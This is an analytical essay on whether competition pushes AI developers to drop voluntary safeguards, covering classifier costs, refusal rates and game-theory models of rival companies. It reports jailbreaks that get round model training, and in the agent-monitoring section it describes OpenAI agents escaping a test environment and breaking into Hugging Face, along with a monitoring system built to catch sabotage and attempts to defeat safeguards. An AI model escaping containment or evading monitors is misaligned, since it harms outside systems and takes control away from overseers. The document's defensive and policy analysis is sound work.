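# Whether laws can shape what AI companies do, and how competition undermines voluntary safety measures

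## The worry that rivals will drop safeguards, and the terms it uses

The companies that build the most capable AI models decide largely for themselves which precautions to take. They test models before release, watch how people use them and block some requests. Much of this work protects people who never bought anything from the company, and it costs money that a competitor could choose not to spend. Two of the main open questions in AI governance are whether such precautions can last under competition and whether a law would make them last.

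In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei raised the worry about programs that detect and block AI output useful for making biological weapons. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has run such a program alongside its stronger models since mid-2025. The company's tests at the time suggested that AI models might already double or triple a person's chance of success in several of the relevant areas. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse requests for such output, but users can find wordings that get round the training (jailbreaks), so the separate program is a second line of defence.

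Amodei writes that in some of Anthropic's models, this second line accounts for close to 5% of total inference costs, meaning the cost of the computing needed to run a trained model for users. This expense cuts into Anthropic's margins. Some other companies have installed similar blocking programs and some have not, and he adds that nothing requires companies to keep them. He is concerned that companies may remove them over time to save money, which he calls a possible prisoner's dilemma.

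Amodei's best-known line on remedies, that "the only solution is legislation", comes from a different part of the essay, where he discusses autonomy risks, the danger that AI systems act against their developers' intentions. He is milder about blocking bioweapons help. He thinks voluntary industry standards and outside evaluation may help, and that defence "may require government action" in the end. Combining the two passages would overstate his claim about blocking bioweapons help.

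### The companies and their precautions

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is too vague for a law, so legislators add thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a model that took a very large amount of computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law defines large frontier developers as a separate class. A business that only rents access to someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the law.

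A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk a model poses, including testing before release, monitoring afterwards, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's blocking program is a classifier, a separate program that screens what users ask and what a model answers, and stops dangerous exchanges. Because it is separate, a company can remove it without retraining the model, which makes it an unusually clear example of a safeguard that a company could drop. It is harder to tell from outside whether a company has weakened a classifier. Amodei notes that Anthropic's classifiers aim to stop step-by-step advice that extends over weeks or months, so a user who extracts a single fact, such as the genome sequence of a virus, has not shown that the defence failed.

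Most safeguards rest on voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that no law obliges a company to make. The most elaborate kind is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic decided in 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The responses listed in these policies range from restricting access to a model to pausing its development, and many of these measures are voluntary.

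A framework does not necessarily bind the company that wrote it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarising the same update, warns that outsiders find these commitments difficult to verify. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, credits five large developers with fuller frameworks than before but finds that the documents have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, some lack truly independent audits, and some leave it unclear who has the authority to decide. Where no law backs a framework, the company can rewrite it, and the worry is that competition will push companies to weaken their safeguards.

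### Two prisoners and two companies

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in early 1950. They were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked on military strategy. A few months later, Albert Tucker, a mathematician at Princeton, added the story about prisoners for a guest lecture at Stanford. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces his one-page handout.

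The police hold two men separately on a joint charge. If only one confesses, he receives a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one. If neither confesses, both go free. In each cell of the table, the first number is the first man's result and the second is the second man's.

| | Second man stays silent | Second man confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First man stays silent** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
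| **First man confesses** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the first man's partner stays silent, the first man gets +1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. If his partner confesses, he gets −1 by confessing and −2 by staying silent. He does better by confessing in both cases, and the same is true of his partner. Both therefore confess and get −1 each, when they would each have gotten 0 if both had stayed silent.

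Only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. Game theorists write the condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) is the payoff when both cooperate, P (punishment) is the payoff when both defect, and S (the "sucker's" payoff) is the payoff for cooperating alone. Tucker's figures fit, since 1 > 0 > −1 > −2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) notes that each player has to know only his own payoffs for the argument to work. Neither has to distrust the other or guess what he will do.

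In the AI case, staying silent corresponds to keeping the classifier, and confessing (called defecting in the game) corresponds to dropping or weakening it to gain on rivals. A company that removes its classifier while its rival keeps one can run its model more cheaply. If the rival has already removed its own, the company that keeps its classifier bears the cost alone. If both remove their classifiers, neither gains on the other, and both face a world where a biological attack is more likely. Whether the real payoffs follow this order depends on factors missing from the story, especially how much a company saves and what it loses when people find out.

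Business also differs from the story because companies release model after model and can watch one another, while Tucker's prisoners choose once, in isolation. A player who expects to meet the same opponent again can reward cooperation and punish betrayal. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play their game a hundred times, the pair did not settle into constant defection.

### Who bears the harm

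A prisoner's dilemma between ordinary competitors can be good for everyone else. Econlib's *Prisoners’ Dilemma* gives the example of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which profit most when both charge a high price. If they undercut each other, both companies lose and cola drinkers gain. So a prisoner's dilemma between rivals is not in itself a reason for the public to want them to escape it.

When an AI company removes its classifiers, the public bears most of the risk. Economists call this an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a decision and that the decider therefore doesn't take into account. Factory smoke is the textbook example. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who had never dealt with the company whose model helped the attacker. Amodei describes the removal of classifiers as a "classic negative externalities problem", which no company, including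 Anthropic, can solve alone.

He uses the two ideas side by side, and they do often occur together, but they imply that companies will want different things. In a true prisoner's dilemma, the companies themselves regret the outcome, and each would welcome a rule that bound them all. If the harm falls entirely on outsiders, companies may all benefit from dropping a safeguard, which would give them a motive to lobby against any rule. Which description fits depends on how much of the harm comes back to the company, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers, and that varies by safeguard. Weight security protects the company's own property as well as the public, and Amodei grants that learning to steer models reliably has some commercial benefit. A bioweapons classifier brings much less benefit to the company that pays for it.

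The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, is economists' standard reply to the claim that externalities call for government. It holds that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, those who cause a harm and those who suffer it can strike a deal that leaves both sides better off. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) reviewed experiments on the theorem and its use in environmental disputes, and report that its value for real problems remains under debate. They found such bargains in practice, most of them among more than two parties, but could not tell whether the results were the best available or merely better than nothing. The conditions for a bargain look much worse for engineered pandemics, because almost everyone is at risk and people have no practical way to negotiate with a handful of AI companies except through a government.

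In a race to the bottom, competitors or governments lower their standards in response to one another. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, which describes a single choice, a race happens in steps. For example, one company shortens its testing, a second does the same to avoid falling behind, and the first then cuts further. Governments can enter such a race if one relaxes its rules to attract AI companies and its neighbours follow, so competition can weaken laws too.

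### Two claims in one argument

The usual case for legislation is that competition will make companies drop safeguards and that a law would stop them. These are separate predictions, one about markets and one about governments, so evidence for one does little to support the other.

Competition might well erode safeguards and a law might fail to prevent it, because nobody enforced the law or because it didn't apply to the rivals that mattered. It is just as possible that a law would work but that companies would have kept their safeguards without it, to protect their reputations or because customers insisted. The law would then add little beyond paperwork, except at companies that had never adopted the safeguards.

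That exception is important to Amodei's own reasoning. He gives two reasons for calling legislation the only solution to autonomy risks. The commercial race will make it harder and harder to concentrate on these risks, and some companies are already careless. He cites the "disturbing negligence" of some of them towards the sexualisation of children in today's models. The worst company can endanger everyone even if others behave well. This second reason would justify a law aimed at laggards even if there were no race and no company ever removed a safeguard.

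In January 2026 Amodei wanted legislation to begin with transparency, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and to become stricter as evidence of danger came in, though he thought the time for a targeted law on bioweapons might be near. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for binding rules modelled on aviation safety, with compulsory third-party testing and a government power to block a model's release. His stated reason is that the dangers have become plain, above all in the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. This argument rests on the size of the risk and would hold whether or not AI companies were racing each other. Amodei also has a stake in the outcome, since a rule that made every developer pay for a classifier would remove a cost disadvantage that Anthropic now bears by choice. This does not show that he is wrong, but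 his figures and his remedy need support from people without such a stake.

The debate has three recurring answers to this worry. Those who favour binding rules hold that a careful company can keep its safeguards without falling behind a careless one only if every company must have them. Others reply that self-regulation and concern for reputation are enough, because companies deal with one another repeatedly. The theory behind this reply is older than AI. FAO's *The unregulated common property*, a United Nations study of shared natural resources, explains how private contracts and repeated dealings can keep users from ruining a resource without a central authority. A third group expects that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves or find ways round them, or that the technology will outpace them.

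The second answer is that competition will not make companies drop safeguards, and the third is that a law would not stop them from doing so. A sceptic can hold both. Amodei wants legislation, but he makes some of the best arguments for the third answer. He writes that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Overly prescriptive laws may impose tests that waste time and improve nothing, which he calls "safety theater". He admits that Anthropic, under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, repeatedly drew lines that seemed important beforehand but "turn out to be silly in retrospect". Such mistakes are harder to correct in a statute, which the legislature has to amend, than in a policy the company can revise itself.

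## What a safeguard costs the company that keeps it

Whether competition tempts a company to switch off a classifier depends first on how much money that would save. Anthropic's researchers published estimates of the computing cost in January 2025 and January 2026, and the second was much lower. Besides using computing power, a classifier turns away paying customers who mean no harm, and other safeguards tie up staff or hold back research and new products.

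### How a classifier screens traffic

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system in which an input classifier checked the user's prompt and could block it. If the prompt passed, an output classifier estimated after every token how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system stopped the answer when the estimate crossed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading at once instead of waiting for a check of the finished text.

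Both classifiers were language models. To train them, the researchers wrote a list in ordinary English of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they called a constitution. They permitted explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, and forbade help with purifying restricted chemicals. They then used another model to generate examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. The permitted list matters commercially because without it a classifier tends to block harmless questions that sound sensitive.

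This design's weakness is that extra models have to process all of the first model's traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that screening everything with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost. Anthropic used smaller models, which helped, but they still ran on every request, including harmless ones for a recipe or a cover letter.

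*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reserves the most compute-intensive check for the few exchanges that need it. A single "exchange classifier" replaces the separate pair and scores each answer together with the question that prompted it. It works better than the old design but uses about 50% more compute. A classifier roughly a third of the size therefore screens all traffic first and passes about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. Since this first classifier only escalates exchanges and never refuses them, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

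Their last step was to replace the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which needs even less compute. A model computes a large set of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it produces. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight fixed in training and adds up the results to get one suspicion score, so no second model has to run. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or some 20,000 times as many.

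In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go on to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the final score is too high, the user gets a refusal. The second stage still uses the probe's output along with the classifier's because the two tend to make different mistakes, so they are more accurate together than either is alone.

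### Computing costs and refusals

Sharma and colleagues estimated that their system, with classifiers trained to block help with chemical weapons, added 23.7% to the inference costs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They based this engineering estimate on a random sample of queries from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, using estimated processing costs per token and assuming an efficient implementation, rather than on a company's accounts.

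To measure refusals, Sharma and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 random conversations from the same service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's web summary of the work. They report that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry, so a chemist would meet more refusals than someone planning a holiday.

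With classifiers, the model refused over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in the researchers' automated tests, compared with 14% without them.

How much a safeguard disrupts ordinary use depends on how strict the company makes it and how many kinds of weapons it covers. An earlier prototype, which the researchers tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for any business to sell. When they applied the improved method to biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones, false positives came to about 1.74% of traffic, several times the headline figure.

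A year later, Cunningham and colleagues tested their final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025. They ran it in "shadow" mode, which means that it recorded its verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or one in 2,000. Their comparison of four designs shows how the costs moved:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
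|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold cut in computation, compares the final design with the second, which uses the most computation of the four. Compared with the older design, the cut is about 29-fold, which is still very large. The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the researchers' side-by-side comparison, the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073%, so the like-for-like drop is about a third, and both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one. The measurements are strong evidence that screening now takes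 less computation, but much weaker evidence that it causes fewer refusals.

Anthropic estimates that the whole new system would need roughly 1% extra computing if it ran on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, a large model. A simple calculation supports this. If the older design added 23.7% and the new one needs 3.5% as much computing, the new one adds about 0.8%. That figure is approximate because the two papers built the older design from different models.

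Amodei's figure of close to 5% for some models, from the same month, is compatible with that 1%. A classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it guards, so it adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper model. If it adds 1% to the cost of a large model, it would add 5% to the cost of a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Some models on sale when Amodei wrote may also have had older, more expensive classifiers, because the new system was still in its shadow trial at the end of December.

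The figures also have different denominators. Amodei's is a share of the total bill, including classifiers, while 23.7% is the increase over the bill without them. That increase is about 19% of the total. The difference hardly matters for figures as small as 1% or 5%.

Nearly all these numbers come from a company with an interest in the subject, but Google DeepMind reached a similar result with its own models. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probe did about as well as a full language model given the same task, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also built cascades, which let a prompt through if the probe's score is low, flag it if the score is high, and use a language model only if the score is in between. One cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth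 of its cost, although the error bars are wide. Google has since put probes of this kind into the public versions of Gemini.

The Google study is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers only one kind of misuse and only what users send, not what the model answers. Kramár and colleagues also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the probes were redesigned, and that their methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A cheap screen may therefore protect poorly, so a company has to compare protection as well as cost.

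OpenAI also uses a two-tier system, in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology. Three of the largest developers use some form of cascade, so the computing needed to screen for a narrow set of dangerous topics no longer looks like a serious burden for any of them.

### Customers turned away

Classifiers can keep refusal rates low only if they target a narrow range of requests. Anthropic gave them a much wider range when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to a small group of organisations because of its hacking ability. For the public version, the company added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). When a request triggered one of these classifiers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered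 it instead of Fable 5 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Anthropic expected this fallback in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and a fallback is milder than a refusal. Still, a safeguard that could affect up to 5% of sessions is very different commercially from one that affects 0.05% of queries.

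Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Silicon Canals reported that the question "What are mitochondria" went to a weaker model, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and the basic mechanisms of cancer. One researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling found that the classifier fired in new coding sessions where the only input was "Hello".

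Anthropic knowingly accepted many false alarms in biology so that it could sell the model sooner in every other field. Dangerous biology was hard to separate from useful biology. Making a live vaccine, for instance, means growing the pathogen it protects against. The company estimated that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Commercial pressure can thus lead a company to make a safeguard cruder and stricter, rather than weakening it as a race to the bottom would suggest.

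By 7 August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Most everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now reached Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still did not. Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company was therefore keeping its best public model out of a market it values highly, having described biology and medicine as the greatest opportunity for AI to do good. Its answer is a separate programme that gives verified life science professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

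Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In late June it added another classifier to close a gap that researchers at Amazon had found. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

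Users can also lose trust in the product. Anthropic at first hid a Fable 5 safeguard that limited work on developing frontier language models. After complaints, the company made the safeguard visible to users and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Forrester notes that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, which may be awkward for business customers with confidential data.

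No one has published an estimate of what all this costs. A frustrated customer may rephrase the question, accept the weaker answer or move to a competitor, and only the last costs the company much. But a drug company has an obvious reason to switch if a rival sells an equally strong model that answers questions about toxicology. The rival gains far more from winning that customer than from saving 1% of its computing.

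### Staff, delays and the monitoring of agents

Building and testing safeguards takes money and skilled staff. The cash cost of testing can be modest. For their 2025 study, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the classifiers, offered up to $15,000 for a successful report and paid out $95,000 in total. Skilled staff are scarcer than cash. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, which took them away from other work. The money and staff required do not grow with the number of users, so they are a heavier burden for a small developer than for a large one.

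Another costly safeguard is to monitor the models themselves. AI companies increasingly use models as agents, which run code and operate other software over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

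Like Anthropic's screening, OpenAI's monitoring starts with classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token. Anything suspicious then goes to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing than the last. They examine the agent's actions, whatever reasoning is available and the whole sequence of events for signs of data theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

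OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it covers, although the figure varies a great deal between workloads. That is about twenty times the relative overhead of Anthropic's newest classifier. Agent monitoring uses more computing because it takes a capable model to determine whether a long series of individually ordinary actions amounts to something the developer did not authorise, while a weapons classifier only has to recognise a topic. An earlier OpenAI monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a full reasoning model, and passed suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026).

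In August, the 20% applied only to training and testing with tools for OpenAI's stronger models, and to all use of tools by Astra, a model then still in development. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the cost reflected internal research. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), so monitoring may now take a larger share of its total bill.

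OpenAI also benefits more from this safeguard than it would from a bioweapons classifier. An agent that breaks out of a test can damage its developer's own systems and reputation, so the company has a selfish reason to pay for the monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. That was more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face.

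Delay may cost more than any of this. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold when it published the August post. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that many other workloads were waiting to be moved to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November it confirmed that its safety requirements slow its releases.

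### What a company would save

Suppose that a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models, before any screening. The published overheads would then cost:

| Overhead | Where the figure comes from | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Anthropic's estimate for its newest system on a large model | $100 million |
| 5% | Amodei's figure for some models | $500 million |
| 23.7% | Sharma and colleagues' estimate for the 2025 system | $2.37 billion |

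The table assumes that the developer screens all its traffic. If it also ran agent monitoring at 20% on half of its computing, that would add $1 billion. Estimating the cost of a delay requires a guess about revenue. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 billion a year, releasing it two weeks late would postpone about $190 million of sales, almost twice the yearly cost of the cheapest classifier. The company would lose more if customers signed up with a rival in the meantime.

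Companies would have had a real incentive to drop a classifier at the 2025 overhead, but they have little at 1%. Fable 5 launched at $50 per million output tokens. If that price covers the cost of computing, removing a 1% overhead would let Anthropic cut it by at most 50 cents, which would lead few customers to switch suppliers. A company running a large model now gains little by removing a narrow classifier that blocks help with biological or chemical weapons and has a refusal rate near one in 2,000. The case is less clear for small, cheap models, where the overhead may still be nearer 5% and customers compare prices more closely.

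Three other safeguards remain expensive: broad blocks on subjects with both good and bad uses, close monitoring of agents, and pauses in training or release. A company can save a great deal without removing any of them, by narrowing the list of blocked topics, raising the score at which a classifier fires, monitoring fewer workloads or ending a pause early. Outsiders would struggle to tell that the company had weakened its safeguards. When biology fallbacks on Fable 5 dropped by 85%, Anthropic attributed the change to a classifier that had become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. A company that had only raised its classifier's threshold could report the same drop and please its users just as much.

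## When dropping a safeguard pays

A company that drops a safeguard saves money and may win customers, but it risks lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A simple model with two companies shows when the gain exceeds the risk, and when the companies themselves end up worse off.

Suppose that two companies sell similar AI models and that each earns 100 before paying for a safeguard. Each decides whether to keep or drop it without knowing what the other will do. Four quantities determine the result:

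- c is what the safeguard costs the company that keeps it.
- s is the business a company takes from its rival if it alone drops the safeguard.
- h is what dropping costs the dropper itself, through liability and lost reputation.
- e is the damage each dropped safeguard does to the other company, for instance when a scandal at one developer turns customers or legislators against both.

The table gives the profit of the company named in the left-hand column.

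| | Rival keeps | Rival drops |
|---|---|---|
| **Company keeps** | 100 − c | 100 − c − s − e |
| **Company drops** | 100 + s − h | 100 − h − e |

If both drop, neither takes business from the other, so s disappears from that cell.

If the rival keeps its safeguard, a company that drops its own moves from 100 − c to 100 + s − h, a gain of c + s − h. If the rival drops its safeguard too, the company moves from 100 − c − s − e to 100 − h − e, again a gain of c + s − h. Dropping therefore leaves the company better off whatever the rival does, provided that c + s is greater than h. The damage e does not affect this decision, because it depends only on the rival's choice.

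Each company earns 100 − c if both keep the safeguard and 100 − h − e if both drop it, so dropping it leaves both worse off only if h + e is greater than c. If that is true, and each company also gains by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

| Values | Drops alone (T) | Both keep (R) | Both drop (P) | Keeps alone (S) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
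| c = 1, s = 2, h = 1, e = 1 | 101 | 99 | 98 | 96 | Both drop and regret it |
| c = 1, s = 2, h = 0.5, e = 0 | 101.5 | 99 | 99.5 | 97 | Both drop and are content |
| c = 1, s = 2, h = 4, e = 1 | 98 | 99 | 95 | 96 | Both keep |

With h = 1 and e = 1, the companies face a dilemma. Each gains 2 by dropping the safeguard, but if both drop it, each ends up with 98 instead of 99. The saving of 1 only offsets the expected legal and reputational costs of dropping it, so the entire gain comes from winning the rival's customers.

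With h = 0.5 and e = 0, both companies prefer that both drop the safeguard. Any loss falls only on the public, whose losses are not in the table. If each dropped safeguard causes outsiders a loss of x, keeping it is better for everyone taken together when x + h + e is greater than c, which here means x is more than 0.5. If x is smaller, the safeguard costs more than it is worth, and a law requiring it would be wasteful.

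### Which companies would want a rule

In the dilemma, a rule that binds both companies raises each one's profit from 98 to 99, so both have a reason to welcome it. When the harm falls on outsiders, the same rule lowers each company's profit from 99.5 to 99, so both have a reason to lobby against it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, draw the same distinction in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat a race to the bottom as a collective action problem for the companies only if it leaves safety below the level the companies themselves would prefer, and they believed that many AI companies wanted to be closer to the social optimum. One of their examples is Microsoft, which asked for regulation of facial recognition. They argue that without liability or regulation, building safeguards against misuse of that technology might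 cost a company more than it gained from them.

A company's position on a proposed law does not necessarily show which game it is in. If one company has kept its safeguard and the other has dropped it, the first gains from a law requiring the safeguard in both games. Its profit rises from 96 to 99 in the dilemma and from 97 to 99 in the other game. The company that dropped its safeguard loses in both. In January 2026, Amodei described an industry in which some companies run bioweapons classifiers and others do not. Such an industry would divide over a mandate in either game. Anthropic's support for legislation therefore does not show that the companies face a true dilemma.

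Even in a dilemma, a company would do better under a rule that bound only its rival, with a payoff of 101, than under one that bound both. It may therefore support a law while seeking an exemption for itself. Under the law, each company can still gain 2 by breaking it unnoticed, so the expected penalty has to be more than 2 to deter violations.

The cost of the safeguard, c, affects which game the companies are in. When c is close to zero, h + e will almost always exceed it, so if companies are still tempted to drop the safeguard, they are in a dilemma. This is probably the case for narrow bioweapons classifiers on large models, which now add only about 1% to computing costs. Companies would lose little from a law requiring all of them to run one.

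A broad block can add to both s and c. If a company refuses questions about toxicology and a drug company moves to a rival that answers them, the loss belongs in s. A law that makes every developer refuse such questions would bring that customer back, but it would not restore the revenue from answering them. That loss belongs in c, because every company bears it even when all of them comply. We should therefore expect companies to resist mandatory broad blocks much more than mandatory narrow ones.

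### When trust is enough

So far, a company that drops the safeguard alone has gained exactly what the company that keeps it loses. In practice the two amounts can differ, for example because some of the keeper's customers leave for a third supplier. Suppose the keeper loses 3 but the dropper gains only 1, with c = 1, e = 1 and h = 2.5. Each company earns 99 if both keep the safeguard and 96.5 if both drop it. If only one drops it, that company earns 98.5 and the other earns 95.

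Each company now does best by copying the other. Dropping the safeguard lowers a company's profit from 99 to 98.5 if the other keeps it, but raises it from 95 to 96.5 if the other drops it. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both stable, because neither hunter wants to leave a joint hunt or hunt stag alone. An assurance game arises when the business a company loses as the only one keeping the safeguard is worth more than the business it gains as the only one dropping it, and h lies between the two thresholds (here c + 1 = 2 and c + 3 = 4).

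What a company should do depends on p, the probability it gives to its rival keeping the safeguard. Keeping is better if

99p + 95(1 − p) > 98.5p + 96.5(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 0.75. A company that thinks the chances are even will drop its safeguard, although both companies would earn 2.5 more if both kept theirs. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, dropping is better by 2 at every value of p, so no amount of confidence in a rival is enough if the companies choose only once.

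Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely. One is confidence (p) that others will cooperate. The other four are payoffs: a large gain from mutual cooperation, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from defecting alone, and a large shared loss when everyone defects. They add that both trust and distrust tend to reinforce themselves.

In an assurance game, credible information that a rival will keep its safeguard can therefore be enough to make a company keep its own, without any penalty. A company can also move first in public. If one hunter has visibly set off after the stag, the other does best to join him. Moving first does not help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, because whoever has already received help has no reason to return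 it. In an assurance game, a company that proves it runs a strict classifier may persuade its rival to do the same, but in a dilemma the rival only learns that it can win customers by being less strict.

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) describes ways for rivals to inform each other, such as testing one another's models and sharing reports of safety incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, but only on models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have feared that going further would draw antitrust scrutiny. He also quotes a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and warned that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces others that can "cut corners to catch up". In an assurance game, the fear that a rival will cut corners would be enough to make a company drop its safeguard, even if the rival had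 no such plan.

More trust can also make things worse. If one company drops a safeguard while its rival keeps it, and the first gains more than the second loses, each may want to do the opposite of the other. That could happen if the market had room for only one unrestricted model. Game theorists call this chicken, and Askell and colleagues note that in such games, companies have less reason to cooperate when they are confident that their rivals will.

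A verbal description of a risk is rarely enough to determine which game applies. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models behave in such games. To build the test, the researchers had a language model decide which of six standard games could fit each of about 600 AI risks that involve several parties. The model found about three plausible games per risk, although they had told it to be inclusive. The researchers themselves associate races for more capable models with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt.

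### Companies that meet again

Real companies choose again with every release, so a company that drops a safeguard today may be worse off later. Suppose both companies face the dilemma with payoffs of 101, 99, 98 and 96. Each keeps its safeguard as long as it believes the other does, and drops it for good once it learns that the other has dropped its own.

The result depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a company values profit in the next period relative to the same profit now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the two companies will stop competing before the next period.

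If both companies keep their safeguards for ever, each earns R in every period, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A company that drops in secret earns T in every period until its rival notices, n periods later, and P from then on. Its total is

[T(1 − δⁿ) + Pδⁿ] / (1 − δ)

Keeping is at least as good as dropping when R is at least T − δⁿ(T − P), which rearranges to

δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the dilemma's payoffs, the right-hand side is (101 − 99)/(101 − 98), or 2/3. If the rival notices after one period, a company will keep its safeguard as long as it values next period's profit at least two-thirds as much as today's. If a period is three months and δ is 0.9, cooperation survives a delay of nine months, since 0.9³ is about 0.73, but not a delay of a year, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

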